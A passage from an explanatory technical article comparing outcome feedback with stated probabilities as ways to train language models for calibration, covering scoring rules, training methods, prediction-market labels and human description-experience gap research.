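# Outcome feedback and stated probabilities as ways to calibrate language models

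## What calibration means and how a language model can be taught it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People often ask these models how sure they are, and the models reply with percentages. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events they describe occur. Suppose a model answers ten questions, puts 80% on every answer, and gets six right. A calibrated model would average eight, so this one looks overconfident. But ten questions are too few to be sure, because a model whose answers are right 80% of the time will still get six or fewer right in about one in eight sets of ten questions.

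A developer can correct an overconfident model in two obvious ways. One is to show it whether each answer was right or each predicted event happened. The other is to give it the probabilities directly, such as 60% for one case and 95% for another. Researchers have tried both, and it is not clear in advance which should work better, or when.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition, that a model is calibrated if the answers it gives with confidence *p* are correct a fraction *p* of the time. A single prediction therefore can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that if a calibrated forecaster gives many events a probability of 0.7, about 30% of them will not happen. Any one of those failures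 is weak evidence of a mistake.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet it gets three questions in ten wrong. Because it gives every answer the same confidence, it also cannot rank its right answers above its wrong ones.

A forecaster can also rank events well by likelihood and still be badly calibrated. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20%, and the share rose with each higher band, so the forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones. But when they gave a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

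### Scoring ten answers

Imagine three models that answer the same ten questions and get the same six right. Model A is the one from the opening example.

| Questions | Result | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | wrong | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 6–7 | right | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 8–10 | wrong | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
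| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.225 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Model C gave 90% five times and was right four times, a gap of 0.10. It gave 60% five times and was right twice, a gap of 0.20. The average gap is 0.15.

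The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 or 0. Each of Model C's four right answers at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and its wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the three wrong ones add 0.36 each. The sum over all ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer got higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that the right answer has the higher confidence. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Model C gives the right answer higher confidence in 12 pairs, lower in 2 and equal in 10, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Models A and B never vary their confidence, so every pair is a tie and they get 0.5,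 no better than guessing.

Nobody should report ECE alone, because a model can get an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as model B does. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to give confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score. ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins, and few papers justify that choice, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so it misses calibration errors. If model C had stated 50% and 20% instead of 90% and 60%, its AUROC would be the same, but its ECE would rise to 0.25. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking, which is why model C gets a better Brier score than model B despite being worse calibrated.

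Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. He complained that existing schemes tempted them into "hedging" or "playing the system" by forecasting something other than what they expected. His score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. His original version added the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is double the modern figure. Ten actual forecasts in his paper scored 0.19, whereas giving a 30% chance of rain every time, the true frequency over those ten occasions, would have scored 0.42.

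The log score, another proper scoring rule, is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better. Using natural logarithms, model C averages −0.65 and model A −0.78. The log score differs most from the Brier score in how it treats extreme errors. A 99% forecast for something that does not happen receives a Brier penalty of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Its log score is −4.6, and the log penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

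### Where to find a model's confidence

All these scores need a confidence number for each answer, and a language model offers at least three.

Verbalized confidence is the probability the model writes in its answer. For example, in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompted a model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Any user can get this number, and it is the only one of the three that most users see.

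Token probabilities come from the model's output layer, which at each step gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). For a multiple-choice question, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, took the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled them to sum to one, and used the largest as the model's confidence. For longer answers, the probabilities of successive tokens can be multiplied, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean. Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text before the answer. When Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only that text, the average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

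Sampling agreement is the share of repeated samples in which the model gives the same answer. Terranova and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the share of the most common reply, so seven identical replies count as 70%. This helps when one answer can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", which splits its confidence in Paris across several strings. They had a second model reduce each reply to a short answer, then counted the matching answers. Repeated sampling takes many times the computation of answering once.

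The three can disagree because a written "Confidence: 80%" is itself a string of tokens, as *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training verbalized confidence, emphasises. The model might give a probability of 0.3 to writing "80%" and 0.5 to writing "90%", but neither 0.3 nor 0.5 is its probability for the answer. Training that changes one of these numbers may leave the others unchanged.

### How training works

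Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training penalises it by the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this process can produce calibration as a side effect. If a model puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its penalty, so training should remove the gap wherever the model can easily learn to make that shift. This argument is about the probabilities the model assigns to answers. It gives much less reason to trust a percentage the model writes, because the base model has learned written percentages only as something people write.

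Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same kind of penalty, but on texts the developer has chosen, typically questions paired with good answers. The model learns to imitate the answers. If the target text after a question is "70%", the model becomes more likely to write "70%" after similar questions.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and used this program instead of a reward model, a second network that earlier methods trained to predict human preferences. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then earns as much as an answer the model had good grounds for.

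Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm most often used for RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale use, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each question. The algorithm subtracted the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. It then made answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a weakness that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to fix.

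### Two labels for the same question

According to the National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, a 30% chance of showers in a US forecast means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at a particular point during a set period, typically twelve hours. A developer might want to train a model on the question "Will at least 0.01 inch of rain fall at one spot in Louisville between 7 am and 7 pm on Tuesday?" The developer could give this question either of two labels.

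The first label, "it rained", is outcome feedback, which records only what happened, coded 1 or 0. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 and a forecast of 90% gets 0.01. This example alone therefore pushes the model towards 100%, and only dry days push it back down. *Future-as-Label* (2026) applies the method to real events. For each event, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B wrote four lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Once the outcome was known, each probability was given a log score, and training with GRPO reinforced the better ones. The experimenters kept the probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 so that the log score could not become infinite.

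The second label is "70%", a stated probability, meaning one that somebody gives to the model rather than one the model produces. On the first example, it already moves the model's probability towards 70%, whether that probability started higher or lower.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, made the same comparison by asking models for one random number from a named distribution. In one version of the training, each example gave the correct probabilities for every possible next token, while in the other it gave a single number drawn from the distribution. Because one draw carries little information, they gave the second version fresh draws and roughly ten times as many training steps (1,988 versus 189).

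### Chance and ignorance

A model can be unsure because the outcome depends partly on chance, as with rain on Tuesday, or because it lacks knowledge, as with the capital of Australia. Uncertainty from chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no further training data would enable a better prediction than 50%. The boundary is less firm than this example suggests, because someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction holds only relative to a chosen model of the situation. Uncertainty about rain is a mixture of the two, since better data improve forecasts.

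ECE, the Brier score and AUROC treat questions with a fixed answer and questions with a variable outcome alike, but the difference matters a lot for teaching. Australia's capital is the same every time the model is asked for it, so repeated feedback teaches the answer. Damani and colleagues note that once the model has answered such a question, its objective chance of being right is 0 or 1, and any probability in between reflects the model's limited information. A confidence of 70% has to be learned by pooling many different questions that the model finds about equally hard. A laboratory experiment, by contrast, can give different results from the same set-up. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. They treated each observed result as a draw from an unknown probability, which is what the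 model has to learn.

Who can supply a stated probability also depends on the kind of question. A meteorologist can put 70% on rain without knowing anything about the model. But the chance that the model answers a question about Australia correctly depends on the model and changes as it learns. Someone would have to estimate that chance, most simply by counting the model's correct answers to similar questions, and the stated probability would then be a summary of outcomes.

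### Why the two signals might teach different things

If the true chance of rain is 70%, an outcome label misses it by 0.3 on wet days and by 0.7 on dry ones, but the errors cancel over many days. A good forecaster would say 70% every time, but a bad forecaster's estimates would all be wrong in the same direction, and collecting more of them would not help. A model that learned from Brier's forecasters would write 80% for events that happen half the time. Market prices are a popular source of stated probabilities for current events, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that they can reflect herding, thin trading and participants' mistakes. Bereket and Leskovec add that reliable estimates may not exist beforehand, and that training on them leaves the model less room to become more precise than its source. For example, if a forecaster says 70% both on days with a 60%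 chance of rain and on days with an 80% chance, only the outcomes can show the difference.

The signals may also act on different parts of the model. Plain RLVR rewards the answer and involves no percentage, so any effect on verbalized confidence would be indirect. SFT on "70%" trains the written number directly. People choose differently when they read the odds than when they experience the outcomes, which psychologists call the description–experience gap, though this may not carry over to models. Each signal also allows a shortcut. A model fine-tuned on stated probabilities could learn that weather questions tend to get answers like "70%" without learning which days warrant that number. A model trained on outcomes can give the average rate every time, as model B did.

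## What outcomes and stated probabilities can teach in theory

Suppose the true chance of rain on certain days is *p* and a model estimates it as *q*. Outcome feedback gives the model a 1 on the fraction *p* of those days when it rains and a 0 on the rest. The feedback never includes *p* itself, but the model can still learn *p* from it, though only if a suitable scoring rule is applied to its estimates.

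### Why the Brier and log scores are proper

Absolute error is unsuitable because it rewards exaggerated forecasts. If the chance of rain *p* is 0.7, a forecast of 70% has an error of 0.3 on wet days and 0.7 on dry days, which averages 0.42. A forecast of 100% has no error on wet days and an error of 1 on dry days, which averages 0.30, so a model that minimised absolute error would learn to forecast 100%.

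Squaring the error removes the reason to exaggerate. The expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't contain *q*, so the forecaster can only reduce the first, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. If *p* is 0.7, the honest forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of either 50% or 90% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%.

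For the log score, the expected penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope in *q* is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above *p*, so the minimum is again at *q* = *p*. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a similar proof and excludes forecasts of exactly 0 and 1, where the penalty can become infinite.

The general definition of a proper score came after Brier's paper. As Waghmare and Ziegel recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, first stated it clearly in 1956. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, which means that every forecast other than the true probability has a worse expected score. (Damani and colleagues' reward, which adds a payment for correct answers to the Brier score, keeps the same optimum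 for the confidence.)

Every proper score gives the highest expected reward for stating the true probability, but proper scores differ in how much they penalize other forecasts. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) define the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating *c* when its true chance of being right is *p*. For the Brier score it is (c − p)², so at *p* = 0.7 a model loses 0.04 whether it states 50% or 90%. Under the log score it loses 0.08 at 50% and 0.15 at 90%. This is why, as Waghmare and Ziegel warn, two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In this example, the two forecasts tie under the Brier score, but the more cautious one does better under the log score. The choice of score therefore matters for any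 model that can't reach *p* exactly.

### Equal gradients on average

Training adjusts a model in small steps against the gradient, which is the slope of the penalty. For a single outcome *y*, the gradient of the Brier penalty is 2(q − y), which averages to 2(q − p) over wet and dry days. If the model is instead given *p* and the penalty is (q − p)², the gradient is 2(q − p) on every day. The two signals therefore have the same expected gradient, and their expected penalties differ only by the constant p(1 − p).

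| Model's current forecast | Gradient on a wet day (70% of days) | Gradient on a dry day (30%) | Average gradient | Gradient from a stated 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 70% | −0.6 | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.2 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

A negative gradient raises the forecast and a positive one lowers it. In the middle row, the model's forecast is already right, so the gradient averages to zero, but each individual outcome still moves the forecast away from the right value. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, illustrates this with a die. The best forecast for a six is 1/6, but no single throw gives that forecast the top score. When a six comes up, for example, a forecast of 100% scores better.

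Research on knowledge distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on probabilities from another (the teacher), has studied this comparison. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, prove that a student has the same optimum whether it trains on the true probabilities or on labels that only record the right class. They also analyse the student's progress under stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of updating a model after each small batch of examples. With true probabilities, the expected distance to the optimum keeps shrinking towards zero, whereas with outcome labels it stops shrinking at a level that depends on the noise in the labels and the size of the steps. Smaller steps lower that level but slow training. In a synthetic experiment, both kinds of student learned equally fast at first, but only the student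 trained on the true probabilities settled exactly at the lowest possible loss.

Their proofs need a fairly well-behaved loss surface and a student that can represent the true probabilities. Large neural networks may satisfy neither condition. The expected gradients are equal even without those assumptions, because their equality follows from the algebra above.

### How many outcomes is a stated probability worth?

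If the signals agree on average, the choice between them depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how wrong the teacher is. With *p* at 0.7, a single outcome has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so an estimate of *p* from *n* outcomes has a standard error of √(0.21/n). With 100 outcomes, the standard error is about 0.046, so the estimate will often land anywhere between 65% and 75%. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,100 outcomes.

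A perfect teacher gives the answer in one example, but real teachers make errors, and their usefulness depends heavily on whether those errors average out. Morad and colleagues model the teacher's error as random noise that averages zero, and find that a noisy teacher is better than outcome labels as long as its errors add less noise to the gradients than the labels do. This condition is easy to meet in the rain example. A teacher whose statements scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an error variance of 0.04, so one statement is worth about five outcomes.

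A constant error doesn't shrink with more examples. Suppose the teacher always gives 75% when the true probability is 70%. Its squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 regardless of the number of examples, while the expected squared error of an estimate from the outcomes of *n* comparable cases is 0.21/*n*. The teacher is therefore the better source until *n* reaches 84, where the two errors are equal, and outcomes are better after that. This break-even point falls quickly as the teacher's error grows, from 525 cases for a constant error of 0.02 to 21 for an error of 0.10.

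Prediction markets give an idea of how large such errors are in practice. People trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so traders commonly read a price of 75 cents as a 75% chance. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared prices with results on two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Among contracts priced at 75 cents on Kalshi, about 89% of the political ones paid out, but only 69% of the weather ones. With gaps of that size, the same formula implies that outcomes would become more accurate than the political prices after five or six comparable cases, and more accurate than the weather prices after about sixty. These gaps are averages over a domain, and Le finds that the error also changes with the time left until the event, so a particular market could be much better or worse.

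A developer can easily correct a known bias in market prices. If 75-cent political contracts pay out 89% of the time, the developer can relabel them as 89%. The relabelled price is already a mixture of the two signals, because Le needed a large record of outcomes to find the bias.

Mixing the teacher's number with the outcome frequency is often a good idea. At the break-even point of 84 cases, their plain average has half the expected squared error of either alone. Similarly, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built on language models, found that prices in heavily traded markets beat the system's forecasts, but that a mixture of the two with about a third of the weight on the system beat both.

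The quality of a teacher's probabilities can matter more than how often its top answer is right. Working with image classifiers, Morad and colleagues converted some trained teachers to average over many plausible settings of the network's weights, which usually improves calibration. In one pairing, this lowered the teacher's accuracy from 75.4% to 74.8% but raised the student's from 69.4% to 72.5%. The student's gain is in accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about calibration.

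### The event network of Lee and colleagues

Everything so far treats *p* as a fixed number and the teacher's error as given. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, ask where a market's error might come from. Their example is a question posed in December 2023: will SpaceX launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024? They suppose that a test takes place in February and that the result of the flight arrives in March. Three numbers describe the situation: the chance π that the test goes well, the chance β of final success if it does, and the chance α of final success if it doesn't. The quantity a model should learn in December, which they call the hidden probability, is

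P = (1 − π)α + πβ

If, say, π is 0.6, α is 0.4 and β is 0.9, then P is 0.16 + 0.54 = 0.70.

A developer has three possible labels for the December question: the market price in December, the price in February after the test, and the final outcome. Lee and colleagues assume that traders reason correctly from imperfect estimates of α, β and π. All forecasters share part of the error in those estimates, and this part persists from one event to the next. The rest depends on who is trading and varies around zero. The simulation then creates *N* similar events, averages each kind of label over them and measures how far each average is from P.

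The December prices had the lowest variance and the highest bias, and the outcomes had the reverse. The prices were the better label when there were few similar events, but the outcomes became better as the number of events grew. The larger the traders' common error, the fewer events this took, as expected from the formula for the constant error.

The February price was sometimes better than both the December price and the final outcomes. Suppose traders know α and β but believe that π is 0.4 when it is really 0.6. Their December price is then 0.60 for every such event, and more events won't correct it. In February the test result is known, so the price is 0.9 after a good test and 0.4 after a bad one. Since 60% of tests are actually good, these prices average 0.70, which is the right answer. Their variance is 0.06, against 0.21 for the final outcomes. The February price avoids the traders'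 error about π because it uses the actual test result, and it varies less than the outcomes because it doesn't include the luck of the launch itself. In the simulation traders can also be wrong about α and β, so the outcomes are still better once *N* is large enough.

Lee and colleagues chose the noise levels to illustrate the trade-off, so their simulation doesn't show where the crossover is for real questions. *N* is a harder problem because US presidential elections, for example, happen only every four years, and elections in other countries are similar only in some respects. For a language model, *N* is roughly the number of training questions that the model treats as alike, and nobody can find that number just by looking at the dataset.

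### Whether a student can beat the prices

Lee and colleagues also argue that a model trained only on market prices will have difficulty forecasting more accurately than those prices. This is because the gradient reaches zero when the model's forecast equals the price, including any bias in the price, so training doesn't reward the model for improving on it.

A student may still beat its teacher, because the argument applies only to errors that the student can learn to predict. If prices also vary at random, for instance because few people traded that day, a student that learns from many similar questions will average out that variation. It may then end up closer to the truth than a typical price, though it will keep the bias that the prices share.

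Current models may still be too far behind the markets for this ceiling to matter much. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from Polymarket and let them search dated news articles. All 12 had worse Brier scores than the market. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498 (most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, which raises the scores). A model that trails the market can still gain from copying its prices. For a model close to the market's level, Lee and colleagues recommend using prices together with outcomes, for example by rewarding the model according to the outcome while penalising it for forecasts far from the price.

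### What the equivalence assumes

The gradients are equal in expectation, whereas a training run uses one finite set of examples. Several things can go wrong between the two.

The standard error formula √(0.21/n) holds only if the cases are independent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes sets of questions whose answers all depend on a common hidden cause, such as which party wins an election. The gradient averaged over all possible election results is still correct, but the model trains only on the result that occurred. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.046 to 0.15. Training on sensible probabilities that a teacher gave before the election would avoid this problem.

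The update rule must also follow the average gradient accurately. Standard GRPO does not, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec show favours overconfident forecasts.

Memorising is a particular danger when a model trains on outcomes. A model that sees the same examples several times can learn that it rained in Louisville on one Tuesday. It can then get a perfect training score by giving 100% to everything that happened and 0% to everything that didn't, which is useless for new days. If the labels were true probabilities, the right probability would get the best training score on each example, so even a model that memorised them would learn nothing false. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) think memorising outcomes helps to explain why older image classifiers, which developers trained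 until they fitted small datasets perfectly, were badly calibrated, while models trained on massive datasets often are not. Fine-tuning brings the risk back because it usually makes several passes over the same examples, according to *Rethinking Early Stopping* by Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025).

A proper score also doesn't guarantee calibration when the model can't represent the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The true probability in their example is 0, then 0.5 over a middle stretch, then 1. The best-scoring S-curve cuts across these steps and is badly calibrated. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its forecasts would improve its expected score. Brier's forecasters were not perfectly calibrated by this standard, because replacing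 every "80% or more" with 50% would have improved their score. A large network can in principle learn such a relabelling by itself. A model's inability to represent the true probabilities affects training on outcomes and on stated probabilities equally, since the expected penalties differ only by a constant.

Finally, the equivalence holds for the number being scored, and with language models it is easy to score the wrong one. If a developer uses SFT on rain questions with the target texts "yes" and "no", the log score applies to token probabilities, and the model's probability for "yes" moves towards 0.7, as it should. If the target texts are "100%" and "0%" instead, the same training teaches the model to write "100%" seven times in ten. Its verbalized confidence is then badly calibrated, even though its token probabilities are well calibrated. Using "70%" as the target text avoids this,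 as does a reward that scores the written percentage against the outcome.

### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

A calibrated model may still be uninformative, like model B, which gave 60% to all ten questions. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) therefore compares calibrated forecasters by their refinement, meaning how well their forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

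Berta and colleagues describe the standard split of the expected penalty into calibration error and refinement error. For the Brier score, calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and how often the event follows that forecast. Refinement error is the average of c(1 − c), where *c* is that frequency. In the ten-question example, model B has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 0.24, whereas model C has 0.025 and 0.20. Model C therefore has a lower expected penalty (0.225 versus 0.24) despite its worse calibration.

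So training on a proper score can easily get stuck at the base rate, even though it should move past it. In a climate where half the days have a 60% chance of rain and half have an 80% chance, a model that always predicts 70% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. A model that predicts the right probability for each kind of day has an expected penalty of 0.20. Learning the difference therefore lowers the expected penalty by only 0.01, and the penalty varies far more than that from one outcome to the next. Even if the days were already sorted into the two kinds, the model would need about 80 of them before the difference in how often it rained was twice its standard error. A teacher who can tell the days apart can show the difference in two examples, by stating 60% for one and 80% for the other.

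## Experiments with people: learning odds from experience and from description

People also learn odds from both description and experience. Parents can read that up to 1 child in 1,000 gets a high fever after a certain vaccine, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children may never have seen a case. Psychologists have studied this difference for more than twenty years, mostly with small gambles. Their experiments usually measure people's choices rather than the probabilities they state, so they provide only indirect evidence about calibration. A smaller group of studies measured calibration directly.

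### The same gamble, read and sampled

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered students either 3 points for sure or a gamble with an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average. Half of the 100 students in the study read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and knew only that each had its own set of payoffs. Each click showed a random payoff from that button's set, so one button always showed 3 and the other showed 4 or 0. These students could click as often as they liked before choosing a button to play once for money.

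Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble. Among those who sampled, 88% did. The study had six such problems, with 25 students in each group for each problem, and four of the six set a gamble against a sure amount:

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 | 48% | 20% |
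| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The first two gambles have the same average payoff and the same sure alternative, yet samplers mostly took one and refused the other, so a general liking for risk can't explain the last column. The two gambles differ in their rare result, which is a zero in the first and a win of 32 in the second. In all four rows, samplers were more willing than readers to act as if the rare result would not happen.

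Readers tended to err in the other direction. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would have to treat the chance of getting nothing as above 25% to prefer a sure 3 to the first gamble, but the stated chance was 20%. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) describes this tendency to overweight small stated probabilities. Researchers infer these weights from choices, however, and a reader who simply dislikes risk would also refuse the first gamble.

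### Samples that miss the rare event

The simplest explanation is that many samplers never saw the rare result. They clicked a median of 15 times, or about seven times per button. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives the condition for most samples of *k* draws to miss an event of probability *p*:

(1 − p)^k > 0.5

A person who draws up to six times is more likely than not to never see an event that has a 10% chance on each draw. For a 5% event, this is true for up to thirteen draws. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 people who learned the odds by sampling never saw the 32.

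Larger samples usually contain the event, but they still underrepresent it more often than they overrepresent it. Suppose 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, with a 10% chance of the event on each press. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that 392 of them will see the event less than twice, 285 exactly twice and 323 more than twice. The average is still two, so the outcomes are not biased, because the smaller group who see the event too often are off by more.

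People's choices reflected how often they had seen the rare result. When that result was attractive, people who sampled the options chose the option that offered it 58% of the time if they had seen it at least as often as its probability implied, and 23% of the time if they had seen it less often.

The samples in this study were also unusually unrepresentative. In the problem with the 80% chance of winning 4, all but one of the 25 samplers saw the zero less often than its 20% probability implied. With about seven draws each, only about 58% of people should do so by chance. The gap of 52 percentage points in that problem is therefore probably larger than a typical repeat would produce.

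*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) later supported this suspicion. It covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points when measured by choices for or against the option with the rare event, and 13.4 points when measured by how often prospect theory predicted the choice. The gap was about 20 points when one option was a sure amount, but on the first measure it nearly vanished when both options were gambles. People who chose when to stop sampling drew a median of 20 samples, and in 36% of trials they never saw at least one possible outcome.

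### How much of the gap remains without sampling error

Several experimenters have tried to remove sampling error, some by making people draw 100 times and others by giving each reader the exact frequencies that a sampler had seen. Across eleven such results, Wulff and colleagues found an average gap of 14.8 points, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1.

That figure is higher than the overall average of 9.7, but the two come from different mixes of gambles. The better comparison is with the 20 points for gambles against a sure amount, because most experiments used such gambles. Some of the methods also reduced sampling error without removing it. Giving readers the sampler's frequencies also shrinks the gap as a side effect. If the sampler saw only zeros from one button, the reader chooses between a certain 0 and a certain 3, and everyone makes the same choice. The two experiments of this kind found gaps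 of 4.8 and 10 points.

Wulff and colleagues also looked at trials in which the sampler happened to see frequencies within a tenth of the true ones. In five of the six problems with enough such trials, samplers still gave the rare event less weight than readers did. So sampling error, though the largest known cause of the gap, does not explain all of it.

### Recent draws

Samplers may also give more weight to what they saw last. A rare event seldom falls among the last few draws, so this would make them neglect it even after a long and representative sample. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws from each button into an earlier and a later half. The later halves predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier halves.

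Wulff and colleagues found the same effect across many studies, but only where people decided when to stop drawing. Where the experimenter fixed the number of draws, the later half of the draws predicted choices no better than the earlier half. The effect may therefore come from how people decide to stop rather than from memory. If they stop as soon as one button looks clearly better, their last draws will agree with their choice even if they weigh every draw equally.

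When people choose repeatedly and see the result each time, Erev reports that they are least likely to act on a rare outcome three rounds after it and most likely to do so 11 to 16 rounds after it. Simple forgetting also fails to explain this pattern, because it predicts that a rare outcome has its greatest influence immediately and then fades. Erev's explanation is that people look back to earlier rounds that followed a similar run of results. Few earlier rounds will match a run that contains a rare event, so people again rely on a small sample, though not of the most recent rounds.

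### Why one success in five is not the same as a stated 20%

A sample gives different information from a stated probability, even when the sample is perfectly representative. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, give the example of a manager whose old product reliably earns $2 million. The manager has seen five launches of a new product. One earned $12 million and four earned nothing. The new product earns more on average than the old one if its chance of success is above 2/12, or 16.7%.

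If the manager knows that the chance of success is 20%, the new product is definitely better on average. One success in five launches is also 20%, but the true chance could easily be lower. If the manager started out thinking every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely, the probability that it is below 16.7% is now 26%. Keeping the old product is therefore easier to justify after five observations than with a reliable 20%, and some of the apparent neglect of rare events may be sensible caution.

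Klingebiel and Zhu tested this with 513 people in two experiments. One group drew samples, a second read a record of the draws made by someone in the first group, and a third read the same frequencies as stated probabilities. Everyone knew the possible payoffs, and the samplers' draws stayed on the screen, so unseen outcomes and poor memory could not cause a difference between the groups. The difference between reading a record and reading probabilities accounted for 33% of the gap between the first and third groups.

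The rest was the difference between drawing a sample and reading about it, which the experiments measured less precisely. People who drew samples had 1.36 times the odds of choosing as if they gave the rare event too little weight, compared with people who read the same record (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.95). Both of these groups also responded more strongly to the evidence than the group given stated probabilities, and more often chose the option with the higher expected payoff.

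### Overestimating a loss and still risking it

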